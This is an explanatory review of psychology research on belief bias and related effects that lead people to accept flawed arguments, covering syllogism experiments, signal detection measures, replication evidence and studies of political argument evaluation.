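# Reasoning effects that make flawed arguments feel sound to human evaluators

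## How errors in judging arguments are defined and measured

Judging an argument means asking whether its reasons support its conclusion. Experimental psychologists have found that people's judgments also shift with features unrelated to that question. The best-studied influences fall into four groups: how believable the conclusion is, how easy or familiar the text feels, how well readers think they understand the subject, and whether the writer has added irrelevant neuroscience or mathematics.

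A short argument from Stanovich (2003), in *The Fundamental Computational Biases of Human Cognition*, shows the kind of error involved:

> All living things need water.
> Roses need water.
> Therefore, roses are living things.

About 70% of the university students given the following argument called it valid: all living things need water, roses need water, therefore roses are living things. It is invalid because the first premise allows that nonliving things need water too, as a steam engine does. The flaw is obvious when Stanovich keeps the form and changes the words: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. It is harder to notice in the rose version because readers already know that roses are alive.

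### Validity, soundness and good explanations

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates this with an argument that all toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that all toasters are therefore time-travel devices. The premises are absurd, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true too, so the argument is valid. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true, so the toaster argument is unsound. The rose argument has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, so a reader who checks only whether each line is true will miss the fault.

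An evaluator here is a person asked to judge whether an argument or explanation is good, correct or convincing. A false alarm occurs when an evaluator accepts a flawed argument as good.

Counting false alarms assumes that evaluators read the premises as the experimenter meant them, and sometimes they may not. If the premises are "if he has measles, then he has a fever" and "he has a fever", it does not follow that he has measles, unless "if" means "if and only if". *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) pooled 39 experiments in which 2,378 people were tested on four inferences from sentences of this kind, mostly with abstract content. Two of the four are valid on the textbook reading, and all four are valid on the "if and only if" reading. Among people who drew the most basic inference (he has measles, so he has a fever), 42% drew all four. Some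 of them may have been reasoning correctly from a different premise. But about another 14% accepted the step from fever to measles without accepting all four inferences, which a consistent "if and only if" reading would not produce.

Explanations need a different standard, because they answer a "why" or "how" question and seldom claim that their conclusion follows by logic alone. A good one supplies the steps between cause and effect. For *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) wrote explanations, at several levels of completeness, of why some candy gives off light when crushed. In the complete explanation, crushing the hard sugar creates static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy absorbs and re-emits as visible light. The circular explanation only repeats that crushing the candy can result in light. Researchers often plant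 a known fault like this, so they know which version is worse without having to settle what makes an explanation good in general.

### What evaluators report

Experiments on these effects record four kinds of outcome, which are easy to confuse when reading the literature. A validity judgment records whether the reader thinks the conclusion follows from the premises. A rating of quality or satisfaction records how good an explanation feels. Agreement records whether the reader accepts the claim, which they may have done long before seeing the argument. Self-rated understanding records how well people think they grasp something, which can differ a good deal from their score on a test.

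The same change to a text can raise one of these outcomes and lower another. Cruz and Lombrozo gave 737 people circular explanations in plain words or with scientific jargon. When jargon replaced some of the plain words, satisfaction ratings rose by 0.40 points and comprehensibility ratings fell by 0.48. Whether a study found that jargon helps or hurts would therefore depend on which of the two it measured.

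People also weigh evidence differently when judging how good an explanation is than when judging whether its causal claim is true. The five experiments in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) varied how strongly a cause and its supposed effect were associated and whether participants learned how one produces the other. Both kinds of information raised both judgments, but learning the mechanism had more effect on the rated quality of the explanation, while a stronger statistical association had more effect on belief in the causal relation. Adding something that looks like a mechanism might therefore improve an explanation's ratings more than it increases belief in the causal claim.

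Self-report is weakest as a measure of understanding, and it is a poor substitute for a test. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, had people read real questions and answers from textbooks and question-and-answer books, such as why some stars explode. Across five studies, people were more satisfied with an answer when they thought they had learned more from it. When the researchers tested learning with multiple-choice questions or free recall, they found only weak evidence that satisfaction was related to how much people had actually learned.

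### Telling good arguments from flawed ones

An evaluator who accepts many flawed arguments may be unable to tell them from good ones, or may be ready to accept almost any argument. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used widely in studies of perception and memory, separates these two possibilities. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) explains how the theory applies to arguments.

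In the model, every argument gives the evaluator an impression of its strength. These impressions form one bell curve for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. If the evaluator has any skill, the curve for valid arguments is centred higher. She accepts an argument when her impression of its strength passes a cut-off, called the response criterion. Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their standard deviation (their spread).

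Take an evaluator who accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones. In a bell curve, 69% of cases lie above a point half a standard deviation below the centre, so her criterion must sit half a standard deviation below the centre of the valid curve. By the same reasoning, it sits half a standard deviation above the centre of the invalid curve. The centres are therefore one standard deviation apart. In symbols, with z standing for the conversion from a percentage to a position on the bell curve:

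d′ = z(valid accepted) − z(invalid accepted) = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1

A d′ of zero would mean that she accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often.

Response bias is an evaluator's overall readiness to accept arguments, whether good or flawed. Analysts commonly measure it as c, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves, which is negative for a lenient evaluator. In the table, d′ stays at 1 while the criterion drops in two steps.

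| Readiness to accept | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted (false alarms) | Gap in percentage points | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 34 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Very lenient | 93% | 69% | 24 | 1 | −1 |

False alarms more than double, from 31% to 69%, although the evaluator's ability to tell good arguments from bad has not changed. Anyone who wants a flawed argument accepted can therefore gain a great deal from leniency alone. A researcher who simply subtracts one acceptance rate from the other, as in the fourth column, will see the gap shrink from 38 points to 24 and wrongly conclude that the evaluator reasons worse. Trippas and colleagues point out that much of the research on syllogisms (two-premise arguments like the one about roses) relied on such subtractions for about three decades. Collecting more data does not correct this mistake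 and makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread, which is often untrue in perception and memory. The assumption seems tolerable for syllogisms, because Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants who had rated their confidence in each verdict, and found no systematic departure from equal spread.

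Trippas and colleagues stress that the usual experiments also cannot show whether a feature of a text makes all arguments feel stronger or leads evaluators to lower their criterion for accepting them. If the feature made every argument, valid or invalid, seem half a standard deviation stronger, an evaluator's acceptance rates would be exactly the same as if she felt no difference and lowered her criterion by that amount. "Response bias" therefore describes a pattern in the answers and does not imply that the evaluator merely decided to be generous.

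Most studies of explanations collect ratings without computing d′, but the same question arises. If experimenters test a feature only on bad explanations and ratings go up, they can't tell whether it raises ratings for bad explanations in particular or for all explanations. Testing the feature on good explanations too helps distinguish these possibilities. When Cruz and Lombrozo did this in a later study, added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points but left satisfaction with complete explanations about the same, so ratings separated good explanations from bad ones less well than they did without the jargon.

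### Comparing conditions

Experimenters usually compare two versions of a text, one with the feature of interest and one without it. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Hedges' g is nearly the same number, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. When d is 0.5, about 69% of the people who saw the higher-scoring version score above the average for the other version. That figure is 58% when d is 0.2 and would be 50% if there were no effect. This d is different from d′, which measures how well an evaluator separates two kinds of argument.

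In a within-person design, each participant sees both versions. This controls for some people rating everything high, so smaller effects become detectable, but the contrast may draw attention to the feature being tested. In a between-person design, each participant sees only one version, which is closer to how people normally read. Cruz and Lombrozo used both designs. For one study, they switched to a between-person design, presented the explanations as social media posts, and dropped a question that might have pointed readers to the jargon. Participants still found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained jargon.

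A close replication repeats an experiment with new participants and, as far as possible, the original materials and procedure. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by another method. Close replications are the more direct check on whether a reported result was real, because defenders of the original can blame the new method if a conceptual replication fails. Conceptual replications are more useful for testing how widely the idea holds.

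Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives a favorable result. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. Meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies into one estimate and examines why they differ. Combining studies reduces random error, but the estimate will be too high if the unpublished studies are mostly ones that found little or no effect.

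### How far to trust a single finding

The broadest recent evidence on this comes from Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*). They drew papers at random from 54 journals from 2009 to 2018 and looked for teams to repeat the studies. Practical limits decided which attempts went ahead, so the final sample was not fully random. The teams used original materials where they could, preregistered their plans and had them reviewed in advance. Their samples were generally large, with a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

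The replications tested 274 claims from 164 papers and found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of them (55%). When each paper was counted once, the share was 49%, both overall and for the 58 psychology papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For a comparison of two equal groups, that is roughly a fall in d from 0.5 (medium) to 0.2 (small).

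Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the teams repeated only positive results, and a result is more likely to count as positive when chance inflates it. The teams had few other published results to choose from. Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of all outcomes reported in a subsample of 200 papers were significant.

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria for replication success and got rates from 29% to 75%. They warn that a single failure can come from chance or from an unnoticed difference between the studies, so these figures don't show that half of psychology is false. An analysis on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, covered 222 original results from this project and another large one. It estimated that no more than 6% were false positives, although the uncertainty in the estimate allows for as many as 26%. This would mean that most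 failures reflect real effects that were smaller than first reported. Among results with very strong statistical support, 21 of 24 close replications succeeded. That sample is small and exploratory, but it suggests that the average rate is a poor guide to a particular finding once its own record is available. For a lone study with modest evidence and no replications, a reasonable starting guess is an even chance of replicating, with a smaller effect.

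Replicating a result doesn't rule out a flaw in the experiment's design, because the replication can repeat the flaw. If the text with an added equation is also longer, each faithful replication will produce the same higher rating without showing whether readers responded to the equation or to the length.

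## Belief bias in syllogisms

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In a typical case from Stanovich, most students wrongly called this argument valid: all living things need water, roses need water, therefore roses are living things.

Psychologists study belief bias mainly with syllogisms because logic determines which ones are valid, and therefore which answers are errors. The conclusions are usually about things in which readers have no personal stake, such as flowers or police dogs. Readers show a similar tendency when judging informal political arguments, but it is harder to separate the effect of a claim's plausibility from that of the reader's wish to defend it.

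### The 1983 experiments

Experiments on belief bias go back to the 1920s, but for decades their results could also be explained by misread premises. People who hear that all A are B often infer that all B are A, and can then reach a wrong answer by reasoning correctly from the misread premise. Subject matter affects which misreadings are tempting (few people would infer from "all dogs are animals" that all animals are dogs), so errors could vary with the topic without any direct influence of belief. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ruled out this explanation by using only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some C are B". Swapping the terms in these premises doesn't change their meaning.

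In Evans and colleagues' first experiment, 24 undergraduates each read four short passages written like newspaper articles, on police dogs, aid to poor countries, smoking, and wealth. Each passage contained the two premises of a syllogism among other sentences. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether a given conclusion followed. The argument was either valid or invalid, and its conclusion either believable or unbelievable. Each student saw all four combinations, each on a different topic. The table shows the smoking versions, with acceptance rates for all topics combined.

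| Premises | Conclusion | Kind | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | Valid, believable | 92% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | Valid, unbelievable | 46% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | Invalid, believable | 92% |
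| No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | Invalid, unbelievable | 8% |

The two middle rows have the same premises. If nothing addictive is inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, those cigarettes can't be addictive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. Fewer than half of the students accepted valid but unbelievable conclusions like this one. The premises don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. Yet 22 of the 24 students accepted the invalid but believable conclusion they were given, as many as accepted the valid and believable one.

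Believability raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the argument was valid and by 84 points when it was invalid. Validity raised acceptance by 38 points when the conclusion was unbelievable and had no effect when it was believable. Psychologists call this pattern the interaction of logic and belief, and most theories of belief bias try to explain it.

Evans and colleagues ran two more experiments to check whether the task itself had produced these results. In the second, with 64 students, one group saw the premises without the surrounding passage, another thought aloud while reasoning, and another did not have to explain anything. The groups gave much the same answers. In the third, with 32 students, the instructions told them to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. False alarms to believable conclusions were less common than in the first experiment,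 but were still 66% and 67%, compared with 13% and 6% for unbelievable ones. The stronger instructions made no visible difference.

### Proposed explanations

One explanation is that people accept a conclusion they believe without checking the logic, and check only when the conclusion seems false. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The explanation predicts that people will accept believable conclusions equally often whether or not they are valid, which fits the first experiment well. It fits the other two less well, because students there accepted believable conclusions 20 to 24 points more often when they were valid.

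The students' spoken thoughts also count against selective scrutiny. If people check only what they doubt, those who start from the conclusion should then look at the premises much more often when the conclusion is unbelievable. Evans and colleagues found students moving from the conclusion to the premises in 31% of the think-aloud records for unbelievable conclusions and 27% for believable ones. This difference is too small to explain the acceptance rates.

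Another possible explanation, known as misinterpreted necessity, is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. In these experiments, the premises of the invalid arguments neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. A reader who notices this may think the question is open and let belief decide it, when the correct answer is that the conclusion doesn't follow. If so, believability should matter a great deal for invalid arguments of this kind, and little for valid arguments or for invalid ones whose conclusions contradict the premises. But believability raised acceptance of valid arguments by 24 to 46 points across the three experiments, so misinterpreted necessity can be at most part of the explanation.

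Mental model theory places the influence of belief later in the process. Its main proponent, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, holds that people reason by imagining a situation in which the premises are true and checking whether the conclusion is true there too. Someone who reads that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive might picture a few cheap, harmless cigarettes alongside some expensive addictive drugs. In that situation, the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is true. To discover that it doesn't follow from the premises, the reader has to imagine another situation, in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. The theory predicts that people look for such alternatives mainly when they find the conclusion unbelievable, and so catch more of the invalid arguments that have unbelievable conclusions.

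According to selective processing theory, developed around 2000, people look from the start for a situation that supports a believable conclusion or one that refutes an unbelievable conclusion. Which kind they look for matters little if the argument is valid, because no situation that fits the premises can refute the conclusion. If the argument is invalid in the way described above, both kinds of situation exist, and people tend to find the kind they look for. In Karl Christoph Klauer's version, belief also directly affects how readily people accept a conclusion, whatever they find in the search. This helps explain why people reject so many valid but unbelievable conclusions.

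Some theories predict that people reason better about conclusions they doubt, but Guyote and Sternberg's 1981 theory implies that people reason worse when the content is unbelievable. They proposed that reasoners combine the premises into chains of relations between sets, and thought that people store and manipulate factual information more easily than other kinds. Evans and colleagues pointed out that the acceptance rates they had found showed the opposite pattern.

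They also raised the more mundane possibility that the pull toward accepting a believable conclusion was stronger than the pull toward rejecting an unbelievable one. Other students had rated the believable conclusions close to the top of the believability scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle on average. This difference could make belief bias look larger for invalid arguments than for valid ones, even if people reasoned about both in the same way.

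In the think-aloud records, when students mentioned only the conclusion, they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 73% of the time. When they worked from the premises to the conclusion, as the task required, they still accepted 54%. This matters whichever explanation is right, because attending to the premises reduced false alarms but did not come close to eliminating them.

### Separating reasoning from readiness to accept

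The claim that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions rested on the larger gap between their acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments. A change in how readily they accept conclusions can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose the evaluator with a d′ of 1 is neutral toward unbelievable conclusions, accepting 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, and very lenient toward believable ones, accepting 93% and 69%.

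Believability raises the evaluator's acceptance of valid arguments by 24 points and of invalid ones by 38. Belief bias looks stronger for invalid arguments, as it did in 1983, although she reasons the same way about both kinds of conclusion. She already accepted most of the valid arguments, so that rate had less room to rise.

Using d′ instead of subtracting acceptance rates removes this problem in principle. For the unbelievable conclusions in the first 1983 experiment, the calculation is:

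d′ = z(0.46) − z(0.08) = −0.10 − (−1.41) ≈ 1.3

Both rates are 92% for the believable conclusions, so d′ is zero. The same calculation gives smaller differences in the same direction for the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Believable: valid, invalid | Unbelievable: valid, invalid | d′ believable | d′ unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92%, 92% | 46%, 8% | 0 | 1.3 |
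| Second (64 students) | 86%, 66% | 62%, 13% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Third (32 students) | 91%, 67% | 53%, 6% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

There are too few data to conclude that people reason worse about conclusions they believe, although these figures seem to show it. If the students in the first experiment had a d′ of 1.3 for both kinds of conclusion and were only more lenient toward believable ones, then, given that they accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, they should have accepted more than 99% of the valid ones. In a group of 24, that means all 24 students, but only 22 did. Two more acceptances would have changed the result from one that suggests no reasoning at all to one that fits unchanged reasoning.

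All three experiments also have a problem with pooling. Each student judged only one or two problems of each kind, so d′ can be calculated only for the group. Two people can both have a d′ of 1 when one is strict, accepting 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the other is lenient, accepting 84% and 50%. Their average rates are about 57% and 28%, which give a d′ of only 0.76. If people differ more in their leniency toward believable conclusions than toward unbelievable ones, pooling will make their reasoning about believable conclusions look worse than it is.

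### The dispute since 2000

Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, tried to separate reasoning from response bias with a multinomial model, which treats each answer as the result of a few all-or-nothing steps. In the simplest version, a reasoner detects whether an argument is valid with probability D. If she fails, she guesses "valid" with probability g. Her acceptance rates are then:

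valid accepted = D + (1 − D) × g

invalid accepted = (1 − D) × g

The difference between the two acceptance rates equals D, however readily she guesses "valid", so it would be a good measure of reasoning if this model were true.

Detection may also differ among the four kinds of problem, and guessing may differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions. A model that allows for all of this has six unknowns, but a standard experiment gives only four acceptance rates to estimate them from. Klauer and colleagues therefore found that the existing studies contained too little information to choose between the competing explanations. They ran new experiments with richer designs and concluded that belief affects both reasoning and response bias.

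Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged that conclusion in 2010. They asked people how confident they were in each verdict, which shows how acceptance rates would change with a stricter or looser cut-off. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives one pair of acceptance rates, for valid and invalid arguments. Adding the moderately confident answers gives another pair, and so on. When the two rates are plotted against each other, the pairs should fall on a straight line if the all-or-nothing model is right, and on a curved one if impressions of strength form bell curves. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) trace the argument that followed in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*.

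"Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs: It's a Response Bias Effect" (Dube, Rotello and Heit, 2010) found that plotting people's acceptance of valid arguments against their acceptance of invalid ones produced a curve, whereas the standard measure of belief bias assumes a straight line. When the data were analysed with a signal detection model, which allows for the curve, believable conclusions made people readier to accept arguments but no worse at telling valid from invalid. Most theories had tried to explain why people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, but that difference seemed to be a product of the wrong measure.

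Klauer and Kellen replied that all-or-nothing models can also produce curved plots. They offered a version that fitted the data better and again showed belief affecting reasoning. Dube and colleagues responded with simulations suggesting that it fitted better only because it was flexible enough to fit almost any data. By then the disagreement was largely about statistical models, and more data of the same type were unlikely to settle it.

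In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) presented participants with two syllogisms together and asked which one was valid. Because participants had to choose one and reject the other, a general readiness to say "valid" could not help them. When the two conclusions are equally believable, believability favors neither argument, so a difference in accuracy has to come from the reasoning.

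In the first two experiments, believability had no effect on accuracy. In the third, Trippas and colleagues showed people only one set of premises at a time, and people chose more accurately when the conclusions were unbelievable. Two further experiments repeated this result. Belief can therefore affect the quality of reasoning, but whether it does can depend on how the arguments are presented. Perhaps people compare the forms of the arguments directly when they can see both, and go back to judging each conclusion on its own when they can't, but the five experiments did not establish this.

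The larger body of evidence favours Dube and colleagues. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis of 22 studies found that, on average, people told valid from invalid syllogisms equally well whether the conclusions were believable or unbelievable. It avoided the distortion that comes from pooling by estimating each participant's responses separately within one overall model. The data made it about seven times as probable as before that the difference in discriminability was practically zero (within 0.01 either way). All but one of the studies drew on the same 16 of the 512 possible forms of syllogism, so the result may not hold for very different arguments.

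Even if people tell valid from invalid arguments equally well for believable and unbelievable conclusions, believability could either make arguments feel stronger or lower the cut-off for accepting them. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with two experiments. In one, each person judged both believable and unbelievable conclusions, while in the other, each person judged only one kind.

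The response bias explanation predicts that the group with believable conclusions will be more lenient. According to Stephens and colleagues, the idea that believability makes arguments feel stronger does not predict this. This is presumably because people who see only one kind of conclusion will set their cut-off to suit those arguments, which would cancel out a boost they all share. The cut-off shifted in both experiments, while discriminability stayed the same. Stephens and colleagues concluded that people need less evidence to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people adjust to the arguments they see. If people carry over a fixed standard from everyday life, a boost in felt strength would produce the same difference between the groups.

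The researchers in this dispute agree that people accept believable conclusions more readily, and the effect extends beyond syllogisms about flowers and cigarettes. In a preregistered study, *Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence*, Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra reported it for a topic on which people disagree about what is believable. Researchers have not settled whether belief also makes people worse at distinguishing valid from invalid arguments. The average effect on this ability appears to be close to zero, but the forced-choice results are hard to explain if belief never affects it.

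Believable conclusions sharply increase false alarms (invalid arguments judged valid) whichever explanation is right, so the dispute matters more for deciding how to reduce them. If people merely apply a looser standard, a stricter one would reduce false alarms but also lead them to reject more valid arguments. If they stop looking for counterexamples, getting them to look harder could reduce both kinds of error.

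### Cognitive ability

The average may hide differences between people. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT Model of Belief Bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias* lists the conditions under which they found this effect as higher cognitive ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time. These conditions all make people more likely to reason rather than mostly guess, so there is more reasoning that belief could improve or impair.

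In the 2014 study of fluency, Trippas and colleagues tested 76 students on 64 syllogisms each and measured their ability with a short test of abstract pattern reasoning. Half of the students read the problems in a hard-to-read font. The table gives discriminability for the 38 who read them in an ordinary font, and figures from a reanalysis of one of the larger studies in the 2018 meta-analysis. That larger study used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long five workers need to make five widgets if 100 workers need 100 days to make 100. The tempting answer is five days, but the correct answer is 100 days.

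| Group | People | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern reasoning, higher scores | 16 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Pattern reasoning, lower scores | 22 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Reflection test, at least one correct | 111 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Reflection test, none correct | 71 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

In both studies, people who scored higher on the test reasoned noticeably worse about believable conclusions than about unbelievable ones. Lower scorers did similarly badly with both. Higher scorers still did better with believable conclusions than lower scorers did with either kind. So ability helps with arguments people are inclined to agree with, but less than with arguments they doubt.

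Less able reasoners' readiness to accept a conclusion depended much more on whether it was believable. With the ordinary font, the lower-scoring group's average criterion moved from 0.24 for unbelievable conclusions to −0.79 for believable ones, while the higher-scoring group's moved only from −0.07 to −0.21. If the bell curves are equally wide, an evaluator with the lower-scoring group's average values would accept about 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with about 39% for an evaluator with the higher-scoring group's values. These groups are small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the contrast shows how two people can both display belief bias for different reasons.

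Differences in ability could help explain why the meta-analysis found an average effect of zero when other studies found positive effects. If some people reason better about unbelievable conclusions and others reason worse, the two effects could cancel out across a large sample. The reflection test results only partly support this idea. People who got no answers right did slightly worse with unbelievable conclusions, but the difference was well within the uncertainty of the estimates and too small to cancel the much larger effect in the other group. A more cautious reading is that belief affects the reasoning of some people in some tasks, and that many of the pooled studies contained too little of that reasoning for the effect to show in the average.

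Sorting people into fixed types would also be a mistake. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues gave each student two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted one argument, nine also accepted the other; of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. A student's response to one conflict between logic and belief therefore barely predicted their response to the other.

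Group discussion doesn't reliably make people less likely to judge invalid syllogisms valid. In a study of 239 Argentinian undergraduates, *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso found that groups who discussed syllogisms did better overall than individuals working alone, but not significantly better on the invalid ones.

### What makes an argument seem valid

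Belief has so much influence partly because people have only a weak sense of whether an argument is valid. An experiment published with the 2018 meta-analysis removed the effect of belief by using abstract syllogisms about letters. Online participants who had to pick the valid syllogism from a pair were right 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Some psychologists nevertheless argue that people have an intuitive grasp of logic even when they give the wrong answer. Part of their evidence is that people often hesitate when logic and belief disagree. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate on syllogisms with this conflict. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, which measured how long people looked at each part of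 a problem, interprets such delays as a sign that people process belief and logic in parallel and need time to resolve a conflict between them. If so, a reader about to accept a bad argument may still sense that something is wrong.

Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, doubt that the feeling comes from logic. They review evidence that people respond to surface features that often accompany validity, such as a conclusion that repeats terms from the premises without adding or removing a "not". An argument of the form "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" has this feature but is invalid. In the studies they cite, about 60 to 70% of people accepted it when the content was abstract, so belief could play no part.

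Researchers normally classify an argument like the one about roses as a conflict problem, because its conclusion is believable but does not follow from the premises. But if the form already looks right to most readers, they have two reasons to accept the argument and no reason to hesitate. The conflict should appear when the same form leads to an absurd conclusion, such as that humans are flowers because both need water. Kosourikhina and Handley cite earlier work that fits this prediction. With invalid arguments of this type, people were more often quicker or more confident on the supposed conflict problems than slower or less confident.

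People probably don't rely only on surface features to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. In the first two 1983 experiments, the word "some" applied to the same term in the premises and the conclusion whenever the argument was valid, and never when it was invalid. Evans and colleagues removed this cue from half of the problems in their third experiment, and students distinguished valid from invalid arguments just as well without it. In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics*, a study of training in deduction, people who had to judge only whether conclusions were believable were swayed by arguments that merely looked valid, but somewhat more by arguments that were valid. A flawed argument is therefore hardest to catch when it is worded like a valid one and the reader already believes its conclusion, since neither the wording nor the conclusion then gives the reader a reason to check.

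## Prior beliefs and the judged quality of everyday arguments

Everyday arguments rarely prove their conclusions. Someone who wants stricter gun laws might cite the homicide rate, which gives the claim some support but leaves room for doubt. Readers are also more likely to have strong opinions about gun laws than about flowers or police dogs.

Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, describe a 2018 study in which Čavojová and colleagues tested people on syllogisms about abortion. Participants had trouble accepting valid conclusions that conflicted with their views and rejecting invalid ones they agreed with. This extends belief bias to politics, but not necessarily to ordinary arguments. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, cite a finding by Thompson and Evans that people's bias on formal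 problems did not predict their bias on informal ones.

Ordinary arguments are harder to study because logic doesn't determine which ratings are correct. Stanovich and West's Argument Evaluation Test, from 1997, uses experts' ratings as the standard, so it is only as reliable as the experts' judgment. Participants give their opinions on 23 topics. They also read an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal, and rate the quality of the rebuttal. A regression then estimates how closely their ratings follow the experts' ratings and their own opinions, each with the other held constant. Wolfe and Kurby report that both influenced the ratings, and that participants who followed the experts more closely were less influenced by their opinions.

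### Political arguments with planted flaws

Another approach is to write arguments with known flaws. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann did this in three experiments published in *Cognition* and described by Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. They wrote good and bad arguments about ten political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and each participant saw eight of the topics. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, for example that the US rate of gun homicide was 25 times the average of 22 other high-income countries. The bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, the researchers had 49 Americans compare the arguments side by side to check that readers could tell which were better.

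In the first experiment, participants rated how true each claim was and then rated the quality of arguments about it. They rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but the gap between arguments they agreed with and those they disagreed with was roughly three times as large.

Stating a belief first might have led people to think that their beliefs were supposed to matter, so in the second experiment half of the participants rated the arguments before giving their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference, and the results were the same as in the first experiment, although this sample was much less educated.

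The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. It compared bad arguments that appealed to an authority with bad arguments that were inconsistent, meaning that some of the evidence supported the claim and some opposed it. A later paper from the same laboratory includes one of the inconsistent arguments, which concludes that abortions should be legal. The supporting evidence is that abortions are safe and that they protect women's bodily autonomy. Between these two points, the argument includes the opposing evidence that better access to birth control would make abortions unnecessary and that they make human lives seem disposable.

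Participants rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones next and appeals to authority lowest. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version that matched their own politics. Since the two versions shared nearly all their content, this rules out better evidence as the reason for the preference.

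Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the inconsistent arguments made little sense on a careful reading. Some readers may instead have taken the contrary evidence as a fair-minded concession. That could explain why inconsistency lowered the arguments' judged quality less than an appeal to authority did, but not why people preferred whichever version ended with their own view.

FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful replication of these experiments in its database entry *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*. The replication, a 2024 paper by Deans-Browne, Singmann and two others, found the same effect of belief and the same ranking of the three kinds of argument. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to British arguments about immigration. Across two experiments with 840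 adults, people rated identical arguments as stronger when the arguments matched their attitudes. Deans-Browne worked on both papers, so neither is fully independent of the original.

### How much belief matters

The three-to-one ratio is easy to over-interpret. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 Americans rated good and inconsistent arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher. Each step up the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, so people who thought a claim extremely true rated arguments for it 1.2 points higher than people who thought it extremely false. The ratio of the belief difference to the quality difference in this study was about 1.8 to one.

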